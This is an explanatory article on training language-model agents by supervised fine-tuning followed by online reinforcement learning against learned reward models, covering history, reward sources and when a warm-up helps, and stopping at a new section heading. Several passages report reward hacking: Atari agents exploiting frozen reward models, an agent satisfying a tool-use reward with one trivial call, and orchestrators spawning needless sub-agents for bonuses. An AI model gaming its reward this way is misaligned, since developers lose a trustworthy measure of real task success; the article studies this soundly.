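# Supervised fine-tuning followed by online reinforcement learning against a learned reward model in language-model agents

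## What the two training stages are and where they came from

Supervised fine-tuning followed by online reinforcement learning is a two-stage method for training language-model agents, which work on a task over many turns by calling tools and reading the results. In the first stage, the model imitates recordings of the task. In the second, it attempts tasks itself, a separate trained model scores the attempts, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use the method for agents that browse websites, write software, search for information and deal with customers. Researchers developed most of its parts between 2017 and 2022, on video games, simulated robots and short texts.

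### A shopping task

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that handles requests on live websites, such as finding waterproof hiking boots in size 42, under 120 dollars, with a rating of at least four stars. DeepShop, a benchmark for web agents, consists of requests like this one, with several conditions on one product. At each turn, the model receives a screenshot of the browser, the page's address and a short message about what its last action did. It writes some reasoning and then one or more tool calls, from a set of thirteen that includes clicking, typing, scrolling and opening a tab. The browser executes the calls, and the next turn begins. The attempt ends when the agent calls the "done" tool with its answer or runs out of steps, or when the browser fails.

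A *trajectory* (also called a "rollout") is the full record of one attempt, from the instruction through every page, thought and click to the final answer. The *policy* is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next output. On the results page, it might assign 0.6 to opening the price filter and 0.1 to clicking the first pair of boots. Training changes these probabilities but not the browser or the tools. The policy learns to imitate *demonstrations*, which are trajectories produced by a person or a stronger model.

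### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning treats a demonstration as one long sequence of tokens $z_1, z_2, \dots$ (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_j m_j \,\ln \pi_\theta(z_j \mid z_{<j}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(z_j \mid z_{<j})$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the demonstrator's next token given all the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.25 adds 1.39 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11, so the loss falls as the policy assigns higher probability to the demonstrator's tokens.

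The mask $m_j$ equals 1 for tokens the demonstrator wrote and 0 for everything else (the instruction, the page contents and the error messages). Without it, the model would also be trained to predict what the shop displays, which is not part of the agent's task. Yang and colleagues use this mask during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A mask can also cover a demonstrator's mistakes. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes leaving these mistakes in the trajectory but masking them out of the loss, so that the model learns how to recover from a wrong step without learning to take it.

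When reinforcement learning follows, this stage is a *warm-up* ("warm start" and "cold start" mean the same thing).

### Where the reward comes from

That loss measures how closely the policy copies the demonstrator, not whether the task succeeds. A policy that perfectly copied a demonstrator who bought the wrong boots would get a perfect score, so the second stage needs a separate measure of success.

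A *reward model* is a trained model that takes an output or a whole trajectory and returns a score. Developers fit it to examples of judgement, such as people's choices between two answers or labels marking attempts as successes or failures. A *rule-based check* is a program that compares the answer with a stored one or runs a unit test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that rules have no learned parameters, give the same result every time and take almost no compute, but cover only what someone can state without ambiguity. A live shop's stock and prices change, so a stored answer to the boots question goes out of date within days. A reward model can still assess from the final page whether the boots meet the conditions, but it will sometimes be wrong, and the policy also trains on its errors. The score the model gives is therefore called the *proxy reward*, to distinguish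 it from the *true reward*, the quality that the score should represent.

### What "online" adds

In "online" training, the current policy keeps producing the trajectories it learns from. The term does not refer to the internet, so an agent can train online in a simulated shop on a disconnected machine, or offline from recordings of real websites.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set the two objectives side by side. Imitation averages its loss over a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning solves

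$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $x$ is a task, $r$ is the reward, and $y$ is an output that the policy itself has just produced. The updates look surprisingly alike. Imitation raises the log-probability of the demonstrator's tokens, while reinforcement learning raises the log-probability of the policy's own tokens in proportion to the reward they earned. (Current algorithms usually subtract the average reward of several attempts at the same task first, so that a below-average attempt becomes less likely.)

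If the demonstrator shopping for boots never opened an out-of-stock page, the demonstrations include no example of how to leave one. The policy will open such a page sooner or later, and its own trajectories will then include both attempts that got stuck there and attempts that went back and chose another pair.

### Measuring drift

A policy that generates its own training data can move a long way from where imitation left it. The usual measure of that movement is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from a fixed *reference policy*, in most cases the warmed-up model:

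$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

Say that only two actions are possible on the results page, filtering by price or opening the first product, and that the warmed-up model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some reinforcement learning the policy filters with probability 0.9. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats},$$

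a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An unchanged policy scores zero. The measure grows quickly when a policy takes up actions that the reference almost never took. Had the reference filtered 99% of the time and the new policy moved to an even split, the result would be 1.61 nats, although the change in probability (0.49) is only a little larger than in the first case. Over a trajectory the contributions of successive tokens add up, so small shifts at each token can amount to a large distance.

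Many training runs include this distance in the objective as a penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the standard form as expected reward minus a coefficient times the KL divergence, so moving further from the reference improves the objective only if the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), whose search agent first imitates trajectories from the model Kimi-K2, sets the coefficient at 0.03 and uses the fine-tuned agent as the reference. Yang and colleagues leave the penalty out, and so does the reasoning stage of *GLM-5*, on the grounds that training improves faster without it.

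### From Atari to instructions, 2017–2022

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a learned reward could train deep networks with a manageable amount of human time. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A network learned a reward whose sum over each clip predicted those choices, and the policy trained on that reward while people continued to make new comparisons. With 700 comparisons, the method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function.

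This set-up used no demonstrations, and the policies started from random behaviour. It also depended on collecting comparisons throughout training. When the team collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley over and over.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to imitate an expert game tester, then trained them further on a reward model fitted to comparisons. In most runs, a program using the game score, rather than a human, made the comparisons. About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the agents to outperform pure imitation in seven of nine games. The demonstrations helped most in games where rewards are hard to find by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained from comparisons alone made no progress.

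The same 2018 paper, which already used both stages, contains an early, clear case of their characteristic failure, in which a policy exploits a learned reward. The team froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, because the agents had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. This exploitation persisted only with frozen models. When annotators kept labelling new behaviour, their labels corrected the errors.

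The move to language came with Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They fine-tuned models on summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, and then optimised against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update). The full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

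whose second term, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the KL penalty with weight $\beta$. They gave two purposes for it. It keeps the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps summaries close to those the reward model saw in its own training. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter result to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the advantage came from length, since the trained models wrote longer summaries, but most of it survived a correction for that.

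*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the recipe to instructions in general and gave it the three steps that textbooks now repeat. These are supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations (about 13,000 prompts), training a reward model (about 33,000) and reinforcement learning (about 31,000). Labellers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In both papers, however, the policy writes a single answer without calling tools or receiving observations from an environment.

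### WebGPT, an early agent

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, had already tried this method on an agent. They gave GPT-3 a text-only browser and questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. At each step the model read a written summary of the browser's state and issued one command: run a Bing search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, or quote a passage. The summary was its only memory of earlier steps. When it finished browsing, it wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited the passages it had quoted.

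Demonstrations were necessary because a pretrained model does not produce commands in the valid format. People answered questions through a graphical version of the browser, which yielded about 6,000 demonstrations, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate their commands. People then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers. About 16,000 of these were used to train the reward model, and the rest for evaluation. The reward model was the imitation model with its final layer removed and a single score as output. A one-point lead in score meant a 73% chance that labellers would prefer that answer. The model's input included the question, the answer and the references, but not the browsing that had led to them.

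Nakano and colleagues then used this reward model in two different ways.

During reinforcement learning, the policy ran full browsing episodes. The reward model scored the final answer, and a KL penalty at each token kept the policy close to the imitation model. The answering phase explained slightly more of the variation in score than the browsing phase and took far fewer steps, so the team followed each full episode with 15 answer-only episodes that used the same references. This roughly doubled sample efficiency.

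The alternative was *best-of-n* sampling, also called rejection sampling, which needs no further training. The imitation model answers the same question 4, 16 or 64 times, and the reward model selects the answer it scores highest.

Choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning. In tests at 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the plain imitation model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the reinforcement-learned answers. Combining the two methods gained little over best-of-64 alone, so the team left reinforcement learning out of the final system it evaluated. People preferred that system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

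Nakano and colleagues offered several possible reasons why reinforcement learning did worse than choosing the best of 64 attempts, but did not test them separately. Making 64 attempts uses far more computation per question than making one. It also reaches many more websites, and the answer is chosen after all the attempts are finished. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to over-optimise, meaning to raise the score without improving the answers. Reinforcement learning also has settings that need tuning.

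The first reason limits how far the result generalizes, because the comparison set 64 answers against one. The team noted that a service able to generate only one answer per question would still have gained something from the policy trained with reinforcement learning. Carefully tuning the imitation model's number of training passes and sampling temperature also closed much of the gap that the team had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning, so a poorly tuned first stage can make the second look better than it is. The 2021 ranking of methods has not held for agents in general. In Yang and colleagues' 2026 web agent, reinforcement learning contributes more of the improvement than imitation does.

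### Which agents learn from a learned reward today

A *judge* is a language model that decides whether a trajectory succeeded, and it acts as a reward model when its verdict is used as the reward. Developers can get one cheaply by prompting a general-purpose model (a prompted judge), or they can train one for the job (a trained judge). Yang and colleagues sorted thirteen web-agent projects, including their own, by the source of the reward. Three use only imitation and have no reward. The other ten divide as follows.

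| Source of the reward | Agents and where they trained |
|---|---|
| Rule-based check | AgentRL and RAGEN (simulated websites); WebAgent-R1 (self-hosted websites); GUI-Libra (no interactive environment) |
| Prompted judge | PAE and WebGym (open web); WebSTAR (no interactive environment) |
| Trained judge | WebRL (self-hosted websites) |
| Mixture | UI-TARS-2 (computer-use sandbox); OpenWebRL (open web) |

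The environment largely explains the choice between rules and a judge. Every agent in the list that practised online against rules used simulated or self-hosted sites, where developers control the pages and can know the right outcome in advance. All three that practised on the open web needed a judge. However, WebRL used a trained judge on self-hosted sites, so such sites don't always lead developers to choose rules.

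The table also slightly overstates how common reinforcement learning is. PAE and WebGym use the judge to filter the agent's own attempts, then train the agent to imitate the accepted ones. WebSTAR uses a judge to filter the steps of its training data and then only fine-tunes. OpenWebRL runs full reinforcement learning, with a prompted GPT-4.1 as judge in its main version and a smaller trained judge in another. An attempt earns a positive reward only if the judge accepts it and a rule-based check confirms that its tool calls follow the required format.

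Large developers mix reward sources by task. *GLM-5* describes supervised fine-tuning followed by separate reinforcement-learning stages for reasoning, agent work and general conversation. For coding agents, its team built more than 10,000 environments from real software issues in nine programming languages. Some of the tests fail before the fix and must pass after it, and the rest already pass and must keep passing. In the reasoning stage, judge models or other evaluation systems chosen for each domain mark answers right or wrong. The general stage combines rules with two kinds of reward model, one that outputs only a score and one that writes out an evaluation. The second kind is harder for policies to exploit, but its scores are noisier.

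Other developers have disclosed less or chosen differently. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, was trained by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards alone. DeepSeek-R1, released with it, kept rules for reasoning tasks but added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* lists the rules as answer checks, format checks and code execution. These checks suit mathematics and programming problems better than a shopping request. Kimi K2.5 has an orchestrating model that hands work to sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives its reward as task outcome plus two bonuses, one for real speed-up and one for sub-agents that finish. The weights of both bonuses shrink to zero during training so that the orchestrator cannot keep earning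 them by starting needless sub-agents.

Smaller projects differ in whether the reward comes from rules or a learned model. *HalluClear* (2026) trains an agent for graphical interfaces by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning on rules alone. The action part of the reward is zero if the agent chooses the wrong type of action. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) trains a reward model by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and uses it to help train an 8-billion-parameter agent.

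Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good result on a given task, lie between these. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that one pass of rubric-based training on customer-support tasks raised the score of GLM 4.6, a predecessor of GLM-5, by 11.4 percentage points on held-out tasks of the same kind and by 6.8 points on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks from quite different domains. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a router sends each trajectory to a rule, a rubric or both, and if the rule's program fails to run, a language-model judge decides instead.

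## Why train on demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Training on demonstrations first is optional in principle. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and several teams have since tried the same with agents. Those who went back to demonstrations usually did so because the policy never earned a reward, made tool calls that did not parse, or stopped using its tools during training. These problems have different causes, and a given model may have only one of them or none, which partly explains why experiments on skipping demonstrations have had such different results.

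### When every attempt fails

Because most current algorithms subtract the average reward for the task, a group of eight failed attempts contributes nothing to the update, and neither does a group of eight successes. When the policy solves a task with probability $p$, a group of eight attempts contains both outcomes with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

| Success rate on the task | Groups of eight with both outcomes |
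|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |

*ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a mathematics agent that can run code, using batches of 128 problems with eight attempts at each. If the policy had a 0.1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, a batch this size would yield about one usable group from 1,024 attempts. With a 20% chance, it would yield about 107.

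*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. Reward is normally flat at the start of a run, so it is easy to wait too long before stopping a run like this.

A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't help when the base model never solves the task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compares four reinforcement-learning methods on a path-finding puzzle of this kind, and none ever earned a reward. Two of the methods estimate the value of intermediate steps by running extra attempts from each one, and the researchers trained these two about five times longer in case they started to learn late. All four methods succeeded on a smaller version of the puzzle, which the base model sometimes solved.

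Larger groups make a success more likely, but the expected update stays small. With 800 attempts per task, a success rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success 55% of the time. The update is small because of the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, one of which succeeds, and picks the right one with probability $p$. Raising that action's score improves the success rate at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 when $p$ is 0.2 and 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. Training on demonstrations instead gives its largest updates when $p$ is small, because the loss on a demonstration of the right action, $-\ln p$, falls at a rate of $1-p$ as that action's score rises. This rate is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.2 and 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001.

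Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For an input $x$ with expected reward $V(x;\theta)$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\Big(\mathrm{STD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's scores respond to its parameters, and the rewards lie between −1 and 1. For a pass-or-fail reward, the last factor equals $(p(1-p))^{1/3}$, which is about 0.54 at a 20% success rate and 0.10 at 0.1%. This is only an upper limit, and the true gradient can be much smaller, as in the two-action example. A similar bound holds for PPO.

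The bound depends on the spread of the rewards and not on their average, so a policy that always earns the same mediocre score is as stuck as one that always fails. This matters for learned rewards. A reward model that gives graded scores will rarely return eight identical values, but if the values barely differ, the gradient of the expected reward is still close to zero. (Algorithms that divide by the group's standard deviation enlarge these small differences, along with any noise in the scores.)

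Razin and colleagues also looked for the problem in practice, using GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the seven contained many inputs on which the pretrained model's rewards were low and nearly constant, and reinforcement learning did little to improve the model's outputs on those inputs. A short warm-up on demonstrations was an adequate fix, but raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for varied outputs were not. On some datasets, demonstrations for 1% of the inputs were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after a warm-up on all of them. The theorem holds for models of any size, but the 1% figure comes from small, old models that wrote a single answer and used no tools.

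### Tool calls that do not parse

An agent can also earn no reward because its calls are malformed. A browser can't execute a malformed click, even if the plan behind it is sensible. The web agent that Yang and colleagues trained took an average of 14 steps per task when its reinforcement learning began. If one malformed call ended the attempt, a policy whose calls parse 90% of the time would get through 14 calls in only 23% of attempts, compared with 87% for a policy whose calls parse 99% of the time.

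Real environments are usually less strict than that. Yang and colleagues end an attempt for format errors only if the errors are repeated. They then give the attempt a negative reward, while an ordinary failure gets zero. The agent can therefore still learn the format from a group with no successes, as long as some of the attempts failed for other reasons.

Reinforcement learning alone is not enough when the base model writes valid tool calls too rarely. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trains agents to try ordinary tools before riskier ones. When reinforcement learning started from the pretrained model, training was unstable, and most of the training data came from attempts with invalid calls or incoherent steps. After a warm-up, rewards rose steadily to almost their maximum.

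Such a policy can instead learn to avoid tools, as *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports. The model in this project assigns work to other agents and tools. Without a warm-up, most of its early attempts ended in parsing or execution failures, and the policy collapsed into answering directly without calling anything. This change increased its reward. Suppose that direct answers are right 10% of the time, and that attempts with tools succeed 2% of the time because most of the calls are broken. The updates will then favour direct answers, even if working calls would have succeeded 60% of the time. The project also included demonstrations of recovery from failed calls, so that the policy learned to read an error message and repair the call.

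### Behaviour the policy already tries

A policy needs more than valid calls before reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only behaviour that appears in the policy's own attempts. The policy's *coverage* is the range of behaviour that appears often enough to affect training. In *Tailored Primitive Initialization Is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy rarely discovers new patterns of reasoning during reinforcement learning, partly because limits on update size and penalties for drift keep it near its starting point. To widen coverage beforehand, they have a stronger model study the small model's failures, write instructions for avoiding them (such as working backwards or checking a result), and produce demonstrations that follow those instructions. On grade-school mathematics and logic puzzles, with a rule-based reward, policies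 first trained on these more varied demonstrations did better after reinforcement learning.

For agents, the most common sign of poor coverage is a decline in tool use. Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of their mathematics agent without a warm-up, both with rule-based rewards. The first earned a reward for any correct answer, and its use of the code tool fell towards the minimum. The second earned a reward only if the answer was correct and the attempt included a tool call. Its tool use rose for a while, but often fell back to a quick check of an answer the model had already worked out without the tool, since one trivial call was enough to meet the requirement. With a warm-up on 45,000 trajectories, many of them with long chains of calls, the agent kept using the tool throughout training and scored higher.

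In the same comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tried two published sets of demonstrations, in which most trajectories had only one or two tool calls. Training on either set first worked no better than skipping the warm-up. A policy picks up its demonstrator's habits, including the bad ones. The next section covers which demonstrations to use.

In *ImagineAgent* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tool use also declined in early trials of reinforcement learning alone. The agent works out who is doing what to which object in a photograph, and can crop the image, look up an action or generate another viewpoint. The researchers guessed that images produced by the tools looked too unlike the model's pretraining data, but did not test this. They then compared the training stages by mean average precision on HICO-DET, a benchmark for this task. The reward was again rule-based.

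| Training | Score on HICO-DET |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.5 |
| Demonstrations only | 27.2 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 36.8 |

The two stages added 6.1 and 8.8 points when used alone and 18.3 when combined, so each seems to have made the other more useful. However, the combined run also had 1,750 training steps, compared with 1,000 for reinforcement learning alone, and about 6,000 extra examples from a model four times as large. Some of the advantage may come from this additional training rather than from the order of the stages.

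### A web agent with and without a warm-up

The web agent of Yang and colleagues is the closest comparison in which a judge supplies the reward. They began with 292,000 tasks from WebGym's collection and removed those that overlapped with their benchmarks, near-duplicates, and tasks on obscure or unstable websites, which left 15,601. A much larger open model, with 235 billion parameters, attempted each task four times, and GPT-4.1 graded the attempts. From the successes on one group of popular websites, the team kept the shortest trajectory for each task and capped the number of tasks per site. This gave 412 demonstrations from 70 websites.

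The 4-billion-parameter agent trained on these for three passes. It then practised on about 2,200 tasks on live websites, producing roughly 54,000 trajectories.

| Success rate (%) | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| After 412 demonstrations | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
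| The model that gave the demonstrations | 66.4 | 63.7 | 56.7 | 62.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations added 12.7 points on average, and reinforcement learning added another 16.4. After both stages, the agent scored six points higher than the far larger model it had learned to imitate, which imitation alone would have been very unlikely to achieve. An 8-billion-parameter version rose from 48.0% to 56.7% after fine-tuning on about 900 demonstrations, then to 68.7% after reinforcement learning.

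Yang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and its training reward ended up close to that of the run warmed up on demonstrations. But on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 long tasks on 136 websites, the warmed-up run stayed about ten percentage points ahead throughout. The gap was widest on the hard tasks, where the warmed-up run gained 22.3 points from its starting level and the run from the base model gained 2.3. The run from the base model improved mostly on easy and medium tasks.

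The gap may arise because Yang and colleagues discard every group whose attempts all earn the same reward, so a hard task that the base model never solves drops out of its training. They did not test this explanation directly, and the size of the gap is uncertain because the hard tasks are only part of one 300-task benchmark. The direction of the gap is more certain, since all three warm-ups they tried ended with higher scores than the run from the base model.

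Other work on agents has also found that those with a weak starting point still perform worse after reinforcement learning. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) ran the same reinforcement learning from several starting points on three benchmarks. The run without a strong initialisation trained unstably and finished last on every task. Among the other runs, the gaps sometimes narrowed during training but never reversed.

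### Where skipping the warm-up cost little

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports the opposite for FactAgent, a question-answering agent that searches an index of Wikipedia, stores facts from what it reads, and answers from those facts. Its main reward is the overlap between its answer and the correct one, with extra credit for finding facts that tend to appear in successful attempts, so it uses no learned reward model. After reinforcement learning, the version with a warm-up answered 49.5% of questions exactly right and the version without one 51.2%, which the researchers call comparable. However, training without the warm-up occasionally collapsed partway through, after which the model wrote garbled JSON (the format for its tool calls) that the system could not execute. This never happened with the warm-up.

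FactAgent's demonstrations explain much of this. They were 600 of the base model's own attempts, filtered for correct answers and valid format. Such demonstrations can make the format more reliable, but they contain no skill that the model lacked. The model also needed little help to get started, since it answered 34.9% of the questions correctly before any training. The warm-up lowered that figure to 32.3%. This experiment is therefore evidence against needing a warm-up when the model is already competent, but it provides little evidence about demonstrations from a stronger model.

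In *AdaReasoner* (2026), which trains a model to use tools on images, the effect of training on demonstrations first varied by task. For the 7-billion-parameter version, this warm-up before reinforcement learning added 24.9 points on VSP, a test of visual planning, and 19.8 on jigsaw puzzles. On WebMMU, which asks questions about web pages, reinforcement learning alone did better than the two stages together. The researchers' explanation is that demonstrations help when a task has a well-defined solution path and hurt performance when it is more open-ended. That is plausible, but a warm-up helped on Yang and colleagues' web tasks, which are also open-ended.

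In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic case for applying reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saving copies along the way. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, or one after the other. The tasks were mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answer.

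After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it matched supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although the policy had never trained on a worked solution. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed, and the headline results exclude them. One would expect a fragile start at a success rate of 2%, since only about one in seven groups of eight attempts contains both correct and incorrect answers.

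On harder, competition-style problems, direct reinforcement learning fell behind supervised fine-tuning. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but not its gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the pretraining data increased that gain, and direct reinforcement learning then matched fine-tuning on one solution per problem. Pretraining can therefore partly replace supervised fine-tuning as preparation for reinforcement learning.

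The same seems to be true of tool use. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a Russian base model, compares models pretrained with and without agent trajectories. Both went through the same warm-up, then reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The model pretrained with agent trajectories trained more stably and reached a higher level.

Bansal and colleagues also found drawbacks to the warm-up. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The team also measured *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly, so the policy became more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not learn to solve new ones. Reinforcement learning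 without fine-tuning first raised both. The team suspects that this happens because the fine-tuned model has already seen solutions to the same questions and explores less.

That effect may not carry over to agents with a small warm-up. In Yang and colleagues' project, reinforcement learning after the warm-up raised pass@k for every $k$ from 1 to 4, and the finished agent solved over 90% of tasks at least once in four attempts. Four attempts are far fewer than 32, so the two results do not contradict each other. The warm-up was also small, with solutions to at most 412 of the agent's 2,200 practice tasks.

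The number of demonstrations per problem also matters. Bansal and colleagues used one worked solution per problem in their main comparison. When they used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, fine-tuning alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1.

### Running both stages at once

If imitation and reinforcement learning have different strengths, a single training stage could combine them. Mixed-policy methods do this, for example by placing expert solutions among the policy's own attempts, or by switching to imitation on problems where every attempt fails. Several papers reported that such methods beat supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

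Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many of these comparisons relied on faulty baselines, because two bugs in popular training software had weakened the supervised fine-tuning. To save memory, the software splits each batch into portions and adds up their gradients. With one memory-saving setting in the DeepSpeed library, only the first portion's gradient reached the optimiser, and no error message appeared. The other bug was that the software averaged the loss within each portion and then averaged those averages, so each token in a 100-token portion counted nine times as much as one in a 900-token portion.

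Fixing both bugs raised the fine-tuned model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix accounted for most of the gain. After the fixes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. A shortened version with 50 reinforcement-learning steps instead of 500 averaged 55.6 and used less computation than either of the two mixed methods for which the team estimated it.

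With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. Llama's pretraining included much less mathematics, so the model depended more on supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning started with a training reward of about 60%. The two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran started near zero and never rose above 30% in 500 steps. Those runs had expert solutions to imitate, but the policy's own attempts earned almost no reward for most of the training.

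These results are for single-answer mathematics with rule-based rewards. One mixed method also stayed ahead on questions from other subjects, scoring 62.5 against 59.9. The comparison didn't include a mixed method after a proper warm-up, which might work better still. Bansal and colleagues tried a different mixture, averaging separate imitation and reinforcement-learning updates at each step. Among recipes with one demonstration per problem, it gave the best pass@32 but a lower pass@1 than direct reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. An agent that places an order or edits a file usually gets one attempt, so fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is still the better default for agents.

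### When the warm-up can be skipped

A developer can check most of the relevant conditions before training by running the model about eight times on each practice task. The share of tasks with both successes and failures shows how much the policy has to learn from. Bansal and colleagues found that a base model's pass@k also tracks its performance after reinforcement learning. Easy and hard tasks should be counted separately, because a good average can hide a lack of successes on the hard ones. Yang and colleagues' base model solved 32% of Online-Mind2Web overall but learned almost nothing on the hard tasks.

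The same attempts show whether the tool calls parse and whether the model uses its tools as the task requires. A model whose training already included instruction tuning or tool use will often produce calls that parse. Failure to use the tools as required is more serious, because rewarding tool calls did not produce sustained tool use in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If the model passes both checks, skipping the warm-up mainly adds a risk of collapse like FactAgent's, and frequent checkpoints make it easier to recover from such a collapse.

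When rare success is the only obstacle, a more finely graded reward can replace demonstrations. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies programming problems on which no attempt passed all the tests. Training first rewarded the share of tests passed. After this phase, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but that was enough for training to continue on an all-or-nothing reward, and the policy then learned the solution. This method needs a task with meaningful partial credit, such as a program scored on a suite of tests, rather than a shopping request judged only as a success or failure.

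The evidence for skipping the warm-up comes largely from rule-based rewards, which are as accurate on unusual outputs as on familiar ones. A learned reward model may be less accurate on unusual outputs. If its training examples came from warmed-up policies, as most of WebGPT's did, a policy that skips the warm-up will start out producing trajectories unlike those the reward model was trained on. A developer who wants to skip the warm-up should therefore first test the reward model on trajectories from the model they plan to train.

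## Choosing the demonstrations and when to stop

Supervised fine-tuning should leave the policy able to finish some of its tasks, with behavior varied enough for reinforcement learning to improve. Developers control both through the demonstrations they choose and the number of training passes over them. Most judge the result by the success rate right after fine-tuning, but this is a poor predictor of how well the agent performs after reinforcement learning.

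### Who demonstrates

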